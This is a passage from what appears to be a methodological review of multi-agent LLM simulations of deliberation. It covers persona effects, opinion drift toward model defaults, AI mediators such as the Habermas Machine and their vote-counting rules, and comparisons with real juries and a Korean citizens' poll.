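In a group that votes, one persona can affect the verdict only by influencing the other agents. In designs that give one agent the final say, that agent's persona can matter far more. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a hospital department in which seven agents discuss a patient and the chair decides alone. The 20 patients came from published reports of a disease that compresses the spinal cord in the neck. The model wrote the case history and risk assessments once, and every run reused them. Only the prompts of the chair and its deputy changed.

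Without a persona, the chair decided to operate at once in 57% of runs. An autocratic chair did so in 93% and an avoidant one in 2%. The chairs differed mainly on timing, since between 88% and 100% of decisions included plans for surgery at some point. The avoidant chair usually called for more tests first.

Part of the chairs' effect comes from the model following instructions. The avoidant chair's prompt contained rules such as preferring the option without surgery, which nearly dictates the result. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of the prompts that described only character and left out treatment, tests and how to run the meeting. With these prompts, the autocratic chair kept 57% of its effect and the avoidant chair 76%. This implies immediate surgery in roughly 78% of runs with the autocratic chair and 15% with the avoidant one, so describing temperament alone still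 changes the verdict substantially.

The same experiment shows how a persona can make a simulation look more reliable. Each case ran three times under each persona. With no persona, all three runs agreed in 50% of cases. With an autocratic or avoidant chair they agreed in 85 to 90%. But a chair that operates 93% of the time whatever the patient's condition would agree with itself in about 87% of pairs of runs (0.93² + 0.07²). Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

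κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement beyond chance was 0.31 without a persona, and 0.20 and 0.31 with the two strong personas, so neither persona raised it. Low decision fragility in a simulated public can likewise come from personas that determine the verdict regardless of the case.

### Reminding an agent of its own position

The one-line reminder that kept GPT-6-sol's agents from changing sides on the environment question had the same effect on the other questions, and it sharply reduced movement in the five other models that Jang and colleagues tested. The line appears only in the prompt for the first speech. The table shows the percentage of agents that changed sides over three rounds:

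| Model | No reminder | Reminder | Reminder, own speeches hidden at the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 48 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-6-luna | 49 | 15 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40 | 1 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44 | 9 | 47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46 | 11 | 43 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 44 | 5 | 32 |

Jang and colleagues repeated the private vote on the same debates with the agent's own speeches cut from the transcript (last column). This restored most of the movement between sides that the reminder had prevented, and GPT-6-luna's agents changed sides more often than they did without a reminder. So the reminder seems to work through the agent's own first speech, in which it argues for the named side and which it rereads at every later vote. In a separate run with GPT-6-sol, hiding the speeches of another agent on the same side made no difference.

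The reminder also changes the verdict in GPT-6-sol's rooms from near unanimity to a three-against-three split, the same split the researcher set up at the start.

It's not obvious which version is the better simulation. Real participants remember what they thought when they came in, so an agent with no access to its own initial answer is missing something they have. Some of its apparent changes of mind may simply be fresh answers to the question. But agents may treat the reminder as an instruction. In the separate test based on a real Korean poll, the reminder named the side the real respondent had taken, which differed from the agent's own choice in 30 to 49% of cases. Between 88 and 100% of those agents ended on the named side. They gave up their own answers so readily that they were probably following an instruction.

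A reader of the transcripts would not notice the difference. Rooms where nobody changed position scored at least as high as the others on justification, respect and responding to earlier points, and their discussions were more likely to include reasons for both sides.

### Drift towards the model's default view

The pattern behind these results also appeared in earlier models. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) had Republican, Democratic and neutral agents debate divisive American topics and rate their own attitudes during the debate. The agents drifted towards the underlying model's own stance, whatever side their prompts gave them, and that stance leaned left in the models of the time. Jang and colleagues based their debate procedure on this study.

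Bandaru and colleagues ran a similar study with newer models, using an outside judge instead of self-ratings because a model may bring the same bias to rating itself. Their Republican agents also moved towards the Democrats, while Democratic and neutral agents mostly stayed where they were. Announcing the final round made the Republican shift larger. The agents were pulled hardest towards a common position in their closing statements, which may also help explain why speaking order seemed to stop mattering by the end. Unlike Taubenfeld and colleagues, they found that agents of the same party pushed one another to stronger views on some topics.

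"The model's own stance" can mean the answer a model gives with no persona or the answer it usually gives when playing the people in question, and the two can differ a great deal. Jang and colleagues report both for GPT-6-sol. The table also shows where the debates ended, converted to percentages. All figures are the share choosing the first position.

| Choice | No persona | Age, sex, education and region only | Full persona | After debate |
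|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment against economic growth | 100 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Penalties against voluntary efforts | 18 | 38 | 43 | 42 |
| Climate adaptation against energy transition | 1 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Renewable energy against recycling technology | 100 | 76 | 12 | 25 |
| More childcare against a better curriculum | 100 | 90 | 79 | 93 |
| Tax benefits against cash for families | 0 | 15 | 11 | 1 |
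| Easier housing loans against reserved housing | 49 | 97 | 98 | 95 |

The debates all started from an even split, yet they ended an average of 7 points from the answer that the whole pool of personas gives in a survey, and 37 points from the answer the model gives with no persona. On both climate questions, the debates finished on the opposite side from the model without a persona. The agents here drift towards the model's typical answer in the role of a Korean citizen.

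If 90% of personas put the environment first, a researcher who wants a balanced room has to fill half the seats from the other 10%, whose answers are unusual for that model. Once these personas start talking, they tend to move back to the typical answer, which looks like persuasion. But the repeated votes and sealed monologues showed that the shift occurs only when personas give speeches, and that it occurs even when they hear no other speakers.

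The persona text can also change the default. On the question of renewable energy versus recycling, adding the life story to the four demographic facts cut support for renewables from 76% to 12%. On the other questions in the table, it changed the share by at most 11 points, so a researcher who tested only those would have missed how large the effect can be.

Surveying a model's positions doesn't always predict where its debates will end. When asked about housing, GPT-4.1-mini never chose easier loans without a persona, and 23% of its personas did. Yet when all six agents started a debate in favour of reserved housing, an average of 4.3 ended in favour of easier loans. The model's default on this question appeared only in discussion, so a researcher has to find it by running debates from opposite starting points.

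### Model against persona

The choice of model changes the default too. Jang and colleagues gave the same 640 personas to all six models. These are the percentages choosing the first position before any discussion, on three of the questions:

| Model | Penalties | Renewable energy | Easier housing loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 43 | 12 | 98 |
| GPT-6-luna | 39 | 68 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 67 | 23 |
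| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 35 | 46 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 71 | 39 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 43 | 48 | 16 |

On housing, the models range from 16% to 100%. GPT-6-sol and GPT-6-luna, which have the most similar names in the table, differ by 56 points on renewable energy.

Two studies that split the variance between model and persona seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, the model matters more than the persona, and the difference grows as more models take part. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), the persona accounts for about 92% of the variance and the model for almost none.

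The first study simulated a social network in which 20 to 40 agents wrote posts and commented on one another's. Each persona came from the profile and posts of an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers rotated the models among the personas from run to run and measured the average number of comments on each agent's posts. With two models in the network, the model explained 10.2% of the variance and the persona 8.6%. With four, the model explained 31.7% and the persona 5.6%, leaving more than 60% for the run, the other agents and chance.

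With so many personas, a statistical model can fit chance patterns in the data and overstate the persona's share. When the researchers tested their predictions on held-out data, the persona's share fell to 7%, 3% and −7% with two, three and four language models. A negative share means that guessing the average would have been more accurate. The language model's share held up, at 7%, 15% and 32%.

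Most of the model effect comes from two models. Every other model commented more on posts by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and less on posts by Mistral's Magistral-Small. In runs that differed only in the model behind a persona, the persona received 11.5 comments per post with gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 with Magistral. All the four-model runs included both and left out Gemma, which attracted about as many comments as chance would predict. The rise from 10 to 32% may therefore partly reflect which models were present, not only how many. In the two-model runs, the model's share ranged from 2.3 to 25.2%, depending on which model the researchers excluded.

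Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had seven models play people with high, moderate or low levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms, with three wordings of each prompt and 50 runs of each combination. Each simulated person wrote an account of a working day and filled in a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three models rated the account without seeing the persona prompt.

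| Source of variance | Questionnaire | Outside ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Prompt wording | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Reruns and everything else | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The persona's share is so large because the questionnaire measures what the prompt has described. The three levels were also far apart, with average questionnaire scores of 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. With only the moderate and high levels, the same averages and standard deviations would put the persona's share at about 71%. Any variance share depends on which personas and models the researcher includes.

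Over 18 turns with a neutral partner, the personas' questionnaire scores stayed the same, but outside ratings of the high-symptom persona fell by 3.5 points (5.5 for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). An agent can apparently keep reporting the character it was given while showing it less and less in its speech, which is all the other agents in a deliberation hear.

The two studies don't conflict, because they measure different things. The number of comments an agent receives depends on how other agents respond to its writing style. In the first study, the model could be identified from an agent's vocabulary 92% of the time, but the persona only 33% of the time. A symptom score depends on whether the model follows a description. Neither study measured a group's verdict on a contested question, so neither share can be applied to one.

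The hospital simulation comes closer, since its outcome is a decision. Across three versions of the chair (no persona, autocratic and avoidant), the persona explains about 56% of the variance in whether to operate at once. Without the avoidant chair, it explains 17%. Bai and colleagues also replaced the model that played the chair and its deputy, which changed the share of immediate operations by 3 to 20 percentage points, far less than the 91 points between the two extreme personas. But they ran the replacement only once for each of ten patients under each persona. With ten yes-or-no results, the margin of error is about 30 points, so the test shows that the personas had a large effect on both models, but it shows very little about how much the models differ.

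### What changing one thing at a time misses

Most of these experiments vary one factor and hold the others fixed. That works if the effects add up, but they did not in the earlier worked example, where speaking order had twice as large an effect on one panel of personas as on the other.

Real experiments show such interactions too. Speaking order mattered in the travel meetings only when preferences conflicted, and in the multiple-choice debates it mattered more when the models were closer in ability. Reminding agents of their positions stopped every GPT-6-sol agent from changing sides, but 15% of GPT-6-luna agents still changed. In Shimao and colleagues' committees, assigning roles and mixing models were each associated with faster drift, but combining them did not produce the sum of the two increases.

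Other combinations have not been tested. Xu and colleagues tried their personality prompts only with the strong agent speaking last. If the 9.6 points from a less agreeable prompt simply added to the 21 points from speaking first, a strong agent with both advantages would win 89% of disagreements. The true figure may well be lower, since an agent that already wins four disagreements in five has little room to improve.

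*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* comes closest to crossing speaking order with choice of model. It varies the order in which Gemini, Claude and GPT speak, and compares the verdicts and how often each model changes its answer in each position. The hospital simulation crosses persona with model but keeps the speaking order fixed. None of these studies crosses order, persona and model on a contested policy question, with a group verdict as the outcome and several identical runs of each combination.

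Such an experiment could be done with 480 runs. Three models, four panels of personas, four speaking orders, and a reminder switched on or off make 96 combinations, each run five times. With six agents and three rounds per run, that comes to 8,640 speeches. The 480 runs would be enough to detect a difference of about 13 percentage points between runs with the reminder and runs without it, if the verdict is near an even split.

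Interactions take more runs to detect. Testing whether the reminder has a larger effect with one speaking order than with another means comparing four averages, each from a quarter of the runs, instead of two averages from half the runs each. The standard error is twice as large, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many runs. A 10-point difference in effects requires about 3,100 runs, compared with about 780 for a simple 10-point effect. With 480 runs, a study would reliably detect only interactions of about 26 points or more.

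A researcher with a smaller budget would do better to drop a factor than the repeated runs, because nobody can tell an interaction from noise with only one run per combination. The choice of question also matters, because the other factors can change the verdict only if the question is contested, such as whether to use penalties or voluntary efforts.

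## The design of the mediator

In the simulations so far, the agents voted on options that a researcher had written beforehand. A mediator that drafts joint statements also controls the options, so its design can change the outcome even when every participant is a real person with settled opinions. The most thoroughly tested example is DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

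Most groups had about five members, who spent roughly 15 minutes on each question and never spoke to one another. Professional mediators call this a caucus, in which the mediator hears each party in private and then proposes something everyone might accept.

### From opinions to a joint statement

A discussion starts with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion, and the opinions average 65 words. Everyone writes at once, so nobody gains from speaking first. But the model's prompt still has to list the opinions in some order, and in the earlier experiments with reordered answers, models gave extra weight to the last one.

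A generative model then drafts 16 candidate statements. It is a version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla that Tessler and colleagues trained further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. This step is the most direct source of chance variation, because each draft is a random sample. If a particular compromise appears in 5% of drafts, a pool of 16 will lack it 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶), and a pool of 32 will lack it 19% of the time. In a 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system had no mechanism to keep the drafts diverse beyond a check against exact duplicates.

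A second, much smaller model, called the reward model, reads each participant's opinion and predicts how much that person would agree with each draft. It learned this from the rankings of earlier participants. Sorting the predictions gives one ranking of the drafts per person. This step involves no random draws, so rerunning it on the same opinions and drafts would repeat any errors in the predictions without revealing them.

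The program uses the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election and outputs the winning draft. In the main experiments, Tessler and colleagues repeated this procedure several times on the same opinions so that participants could rank several winning drafts themselves. The group's vote then decided the initial statement. This vote can correct a bad prediction, but only if a better draft won one of the simulated elections.

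Next, participants privately write critiques of the initial statement. The generative model reads these along with the opinions and the statement, and the drafting, predicting and voting start again. At the end, participants choose between the initial statement and the revised one. Luck in the first round carries over into the second because participants critique the winning statement, so two groups with identical opinions could spend the second round on different statements.

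### One set of rankings, two winners

The follow-up paper credits the simulated election with most of the system's success in winning endorsement. The result of an election also depends on how the program counts the ballots. Suppose the reward model predicts these rankings for a group of five:

| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and picks the one that beats all the others. If the preferences run in a circle and no statement does, the method compares chains of pairwise wins and judges each chain by its weakest win. Suppose three voters rank three statements in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A wins. The Borda count, another common rule, gives two points for a first place and one for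 a second. A then gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins.

Both rules are defensible. The Schulze method picks the statement that three people like most and the other two like least, while the Borda count picks the one that nobody ranks last.

Tessler and colleagues chose a rule under which near-identical drafts don't split the vote. If the example had a fourth statement, a copy of A with a few words changed, and everyone ranked it directly below A, the Borda count with three points for first place would give A 11 points and B 9. The winner would change because the generative model wrote A twice. Under the Schulze method, A wins with or without the copy. Near-copies are likely among 16 samples from one model, and under the Borda count they would add variation between runs.

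The Schulze method has its own weakness here, since a wrong prediction about one of the three A supporters would make B win. Suppose the reward model has an independent 80% chance of correctly predicting each person's preference between A and B. Leaving C aside, A would then win the simulated election only 65% of the time, although it would win every time on real ballots.

An earlier version of the system used predicted strengths of preference instead of rankings. Its designers tried rules ranging from one that weighs everyone equally to one, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, that considers only the most dissatisfied participant. The follow-up says the counting rule could be used to deliberately amplify a minority, but warns that comparing strengths of preference gives people a reason to exaggerate. The Borda count can also be manipulated. If the three A supporters claim to like B least,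 A wins with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4.

### How groups responded

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. The mediator earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human ones 105, but participants still agreed more with the machine's after an adjustment for length. The human mediators were amateurs with some training, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional.

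The critique round improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68% of the time. To check whether they preferred it simply because they had put work into it, Tessler and colleagues had new groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked that version's statements higher.

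The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in a control condition where participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, so reading other people's views does not explain the effect of the joint statements. In a looser comparison, groups converged about as much in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the effect may come from this kind of mediation and not from the language model.

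To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers and measured where it fell on a line between "I agree" and "I disagree". They then found the mix of majority and minority opinions that best matched each statement's position. People in the minority made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because the minority writes the sharpest critiques of a first draft that suits the majority. The measure is rough, since a text's position on this line explains only 41% of the variation in people's stated opinions. If the shift is real, the number of critique rounds affects how much influence a minority has.

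Among participants, the majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how often a group's statements leaned towards the majority and how far its members moved that way.

In a separate experiment, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed the same nine questions in small groups over three weeks. This is the closest the study comes to rerunning a deliberation, although each group had different members. On five questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%.

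That consistency could come from the strength of the arguments or from a bias in the model. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards agreeing with a proposal when their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. But their estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data fit anything from no effect to about twice the estimate. The test also measures only which side a statement favours, so it would not detect a bias in which arguments the model includes.

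### Objections to the procedure

Several critics have questioned what the participants' approval means. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a letter by the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and the model's tuning. In the example with three statements, a group that received statement A could not know that B had lost only because of the counting rule.

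The available evidence doesn't settle this. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but that knowledge could itself make the statements seem impartial. In surveys, they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, but people who wrongly believe a system is neutral would say the same. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues also worry that people may distrust a fair result because an algorithm produced it. They suggest showing participants the predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. A direct test would be to tell half the groups, chosen at random, how the counting works and which statement would have won under another rule. If those groups endorsed their statement less than the others did, that would strongly support Cohen and Kugelberg's argument.

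Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the idea of democracy built into the design. In his view, the design overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private exchange, and reduces people to writing and rating opinions.

On the first point, Tessler and colleagues reply that a joint statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair account of where they disagree, and the follow-up describes a possible mediator that would report that the group "agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This reply is only partly convincing, because the reward model was trained on people's rankings of statements by how much they agreed with them. A list of disagreements will therefore be chosen only if participants prefer it to a compromise. The follow-up also warns that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce bland statements.

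Tessler and colleagues concede that people who deliberate privately and never meet miss the chance to build relationships, but privacy also protects them from dominant speakers and from the wish to please. Which matters more depends on the purpose. Neighbours who must live with a decision may need the trust that comes from talking, but a ministry that wants to know what people think may not need it.

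The follow-up's reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, in which case their ballots would count for less without anyone noticing. For large groups, the follow-up proposes seating a thousand residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, each of which would agree on a statement. The mediator would then look for common ground among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. If each level simply adopted its majority's view, 216 people could decide the outcome for everyone (six at a table, at six tables in each of six clusters). Random seating makes such an extreme result very unlikely, and a good mediator would not just follow the majority. But when opinion is close to evenly split, the seating could still affect the outcome.

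### Facilitators with a personality

A facilitator who steers a discussion has less control than a mediator who writes the statement. Okuhara and Ito tested a facilitator in *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index* (2025). The facilitator and three participants, all played by Anthropic's Claude 3.5, had to agree on one meaningful way to enrich one's life. The facilitator's prompt set one of the Big Five traits to high or low, which gave ten conditions. The results cover six discussions per condition, although the method description says three.

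Automated scores for discussion quality ranged only from 8.20 to 8.50 out of 10 across the conditions, and the differences were not significant in the overall test. Discussions led by facilitators with low agreeableness scored slightly higher than those led by facilitators with high agreeableness (8.40 against 8.20, p = 0.03). Okuhara and Ito suggest that a more critical facilitator prevents a group from agreeing too early. But they compared high and low settings for five traits, and at least one of five tests would give a p-value that low by chance about 14% of the time.

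Respect scored about 9 in every condition, which left little room for differences. More importantly, the study measured how well the groups discussed the question, not what they agreed on, and equally courteous discussions could reach different answers under different facilitators. The Chair in Shimao and colleagues' committees and the head of the simulated hospital department did change outcomes, but the Chair had to draw the views together and the department head made the decision alone.

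### Agents that vote on a user's behalf

In the Habermas Machine, a model predicts people's votes, but people then vote themselves. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website, Habermolt, where an AI agent interviews a user, keeps a written record of the user's views, and then joins deliberations on its own. The agent writes an opinion, may propose a joint statement, and ranks everyone's proposals for the user. The Schulze method picks a winner, which can change as agents join or users edit what their agents wrote. A new statement starts in the middle of every existing agent's ranking, so its initial position depends on when it arrives.

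The agents' opinions resemble one another more than their users' views probably do. Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each deliberation (1 means identical in direction). It averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. The second figure comes from only 33 opinions, and users who complete an interview may differ from those who don't. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion.

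Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement, in ten deliberations. Some used a single call to a language model, while others had agents rank a pool of statements. Two judge models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated how often an agent would prefer each statement to a plain baseline, and rated from 1 to 5 how specific a plan it offered. Four of the ten methods were:

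| Method | Preferred to baseline (OpenAI judge) | Preferred to baseline (Anthropic judge) | Specificity (OpenAI judge) | Specificity (Anthropic judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, baseline prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One call, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Agents' rankings, Schulze method | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry method | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

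The last two rows use the same ballots. The Bradley–Terry method estimates a strength for each statement from all the pairwise results, and its winners scored slightly lower on preference than the Schulze method's. The counting rule apparently made little difference in these deliberations, but there were only ten, and it could matter in a close case.

The prompt made a much larger difference. Telling the model to be specific roughly doubled the specificity score with both judges. Low and colleagues conclude that agents do not recognise the specific statement as their own, but only the OpenAI judge's scores support this. The Anthropic judge scored the specific statement almost as high as the statements the agents had chosen. Averaging the two judges hides this disagreement, which is far larger than the gap between the two counting rules.

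### Rerunning a mediator

None of these studies shows how much a mediator's statement varies between runs on the same opinions, or how it changes when a different language model does the mediating. The Habermas Machine ran several times on each set of opinions, but the 2024 article does not report how much its outputs differed. Tessler and colleagues also compared their trained models with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they had only prompted. Their reward model performed better, but that comparison measures quality and doesn't show whether groups would have ended up with a different statement. In Habermolt, one model wrote the statements for all ten methods.

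Much of the missing experiment would need no new participants, because Tessler and colleagues have published their data. A researcher could take the opinions of 100 groups of five and have two generative models each draft ten pools of 16 statements per group, for 32,000 drafts. Two reward models would then predict how much each member agrees with each draft, for 320,000 predictions. Counting every set of ballots under both the Schulze and the Borda rule would take very little compute. Both reward models would score the same drafts, and both rules would count the same ballots, so random differences between samples would not affect those comparisons. Shuffling the opinions in the prompt for half the pools would test the effect of their order.

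Two runs will almost never produce the same text, so researchers need another way to decide whether their verdicts differ. A simple check is to classify each winning statement as supporting the proposal, opposing it or taking no side, which allows the usual calculation of decision fragility. A second is to show people the winning statements from two runs and ask whether they would endorse each. Neither check is enough alone, because people may endorse two statements that commit them to different policies.

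The critique round can't be rerun in the same way, because people who have been through a discussion may have changed their minds, so the researcher would have to assign new groups at random to different versions of the mediator. The published results imply that the change in a group's agreement score has a standard deviation of about 32 points. Detecting an eight-point difference between two versions, which is as large as the average effect of mediation, would therefore take about 250 discussions with each version, and detecting a four-point difference would take about 1,000.

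## Comparison with groups of real people

If a researcher could rerun a human deliberation, the verdict would sometimes change too. In a 2025 national survey, 54% of Koreans preferred penalties to voluntary efforts for solving environmental problems. Suppose a researcher drew six Koreans at random and counted their votes without any discussion. Penalties would win 42% of the time, lose 27% of the time and tie 31% of the time, so two such groups would reach different results about 65% of the time. A simulation that gave the same verdict on every run would imitate these groups poorly. Simulated verdicts should vary about as much as those of real groups, so researchers need to measure how much real groups vary.

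### How much real groups vary

A real panel usually meets once, so nobody knows what a second panel would have decided. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) avoided this problem with an online music market where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", all starting from zero downloads, and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

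Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. To find out how much two crowds differ merely because they contain different people, they randomly split the participants who saw no download counts into two halves, 1,000 times. The worlds differed from one another more than these halves did. The differences between worlds grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity and so made other people's choices harder to ignore. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with 2,930 participants whose backgrounds and tastes were quite different.

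Social influence therefore makes human outcomes less repeatable, beyond the variation caused by who takes part. But people who download songs don't exchange arguments or reach a joint verdict, and there is much less evidence on groups that do. Tully et al. (2018) asked two citizens' juries of 17 people each how far patients should control access to their medical records. Each jury sat for three days and questioned expert witnesses. Of the 34 jurors, 17 became more willing to share records for public benefit and two became less willing. The juries concluded that patients should be told about any such scheme and be able to opt out. Their agreement is encouraging but limited evidence of repeatability, because two panels choosing between two verdicts by coin toss would also agree half the time.

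Mock juries provide more repetitions. For the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, 64 juries watched a film of either a rape trial or an assault trial and then deliberated for up to 90 minutes. The 863 participants sat in juries of 12 or 15, under a unanimity or simple majority rule, according to Ipsos' *Getting inside the jury room*. Half the juries could also choose Scotland's third verdict, "not proven", which acquits the accused. Lorimer's *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* reports that, among these 32 juries, just under 19% of those that saw the rape trial convicted, as did 6% of those that saw the assault trial. These rates match three convictions in 16 juries and one in 16. If those were the counts, two juries that saw the rape trial would disagree about whether to convict 33% of the time, and two that saw the assault trial 13% of the time. These figures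 combine chance with the effects of jury size and voting rule.

The study found no statistically significant difference in jury verdicts between its conditions, though individual jurors' verdicts did differ. With 64 juries, 32 on each side of a comparison, it could reliably detect only differences of about 35 percentage points or more near an even split. In *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*, Roper used 110 mock juries and found that larger ones hang more often, so human verdicts also depend on how a study is designed.

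The closest human equivalent to rerunning a simulation with the same personas is an experiment described by JD Supra, a legal commentary website, in which 1,403 people took part in 259 online trials by text chat. Some groups met again to decide a parallel case, under new pseudonyms so that members would not recognise each other. The groups were generally consistent across the two cases. This suggests that much of the variation between human juries comes from who sits on them, although the two cases were not identical and people may bring the same habits to both.

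A simulation that keeps its six personas fixed and changes only the seed leaves out the variation that comes from different groups having different members. For a fair comparison with real groups, the researcher has to draw new personas for every run.

### A replay of the Shin-Kori poll

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and the panel recommended resuming construction. Members answered a survey at the start, another after presentations and study materials, and a final one after a three-day session. Among members who had chosen a side, the share in favour of resuming was 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% in the second and 59.2% in the last.

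Jang and colleagues simulated the poll with 498 agents per model, each built from the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent to the first survey. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's arguments, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming among those who chose a side. The last column shows debates with the one-line reminder, which here named the side the real respondent had taken.

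| | First survey | After reading | After debate | After sealed monologue | After debate with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
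| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The real session moved the share by 0.1 percentage points, while the simulated debates moved it by up to 18. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the panel recommended, although GPT-4.1-mini's 49.1% is too close to 50% to be conclusive. The reminder reversed the majority in five of the six models, mostly because agents take the side they are told to take.

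Variation between reruns can't explain the mismatch. Jang and colleagues repeated the two surveys before the discussion for each of the three conditions, and a model's share never varied by more than five points between repeats. After the debate, the models were 10 to 29 points away from the panel. They had also moved closer to one another, with their shares spanning 60 points in the first survey and 19 points after the debate. Someone who checked only whether the models agreed would have become more confident as the simulation went on and ended up with the wrong verdict.

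The panel's share stayed steady even though the proportion of undecided members fell from 35.8% at the first survey to 3.3% by the end. As a percentage of the whole panel, support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. When the simulated agents could also reserve judgment, the undecided share fell with every model, as it did in the panel. The simulations were much less accurate about the size of the change. Depending on the model, between 11 and 67% of agents were undecided at the start, and between 0 and 27% after the debate.

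The agents were also fairly good at telling which groups were more supportive of nuclear power. Jang and colleagues compared groups by sex, age, region and party. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the agents ranked them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. However, the average error in a group's share was 10 to 32 points.

Every model knew the result of the real poll when asked directly. To see whether this knowledge affected the replay, Jang and colleagues gave the plant and the nearby places invented names. No model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final share fell from 45% to 19%. The real name may have been pulling some models towards the known result, but the new names also removed whatever else the models associate with the real site.

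The real session had expert presentations, questions and moderators. In the simulated debate, the agents had only two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and spoke only three times. The replay therefore shows only that this procedure fails to reproduce the panel, and a richer one might do better. But five of the six models already differed significantly from the panel in the first survey, before the debate, when the agents only had to give the opinion of a person whose age, occupation and party they knew.

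### Rooms that end in the same place

The policy debates on the environment and the birth rate show why a model's runs can agree with one another and still be wrong. Jang and colleagues started GPT-6-sol's rooms with all six agents on one side, all six on the other, or an even split. On six of the seven questions, the three kinds of room ended close together, sometimes with a majority for a position that no agent had held at the start. On five of the seven, the population's share lay outside the range where the rooms ended.

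The next table compares the rooms that started evenly split with the national surveys. Both columns show the percentage for the first position.

| Choice | Korean public | After simulated debate |
|---|---|---|
| Environment against economic growth | 68 | 95 |
| Penalties against voluntary efforts | 54 | 42 |
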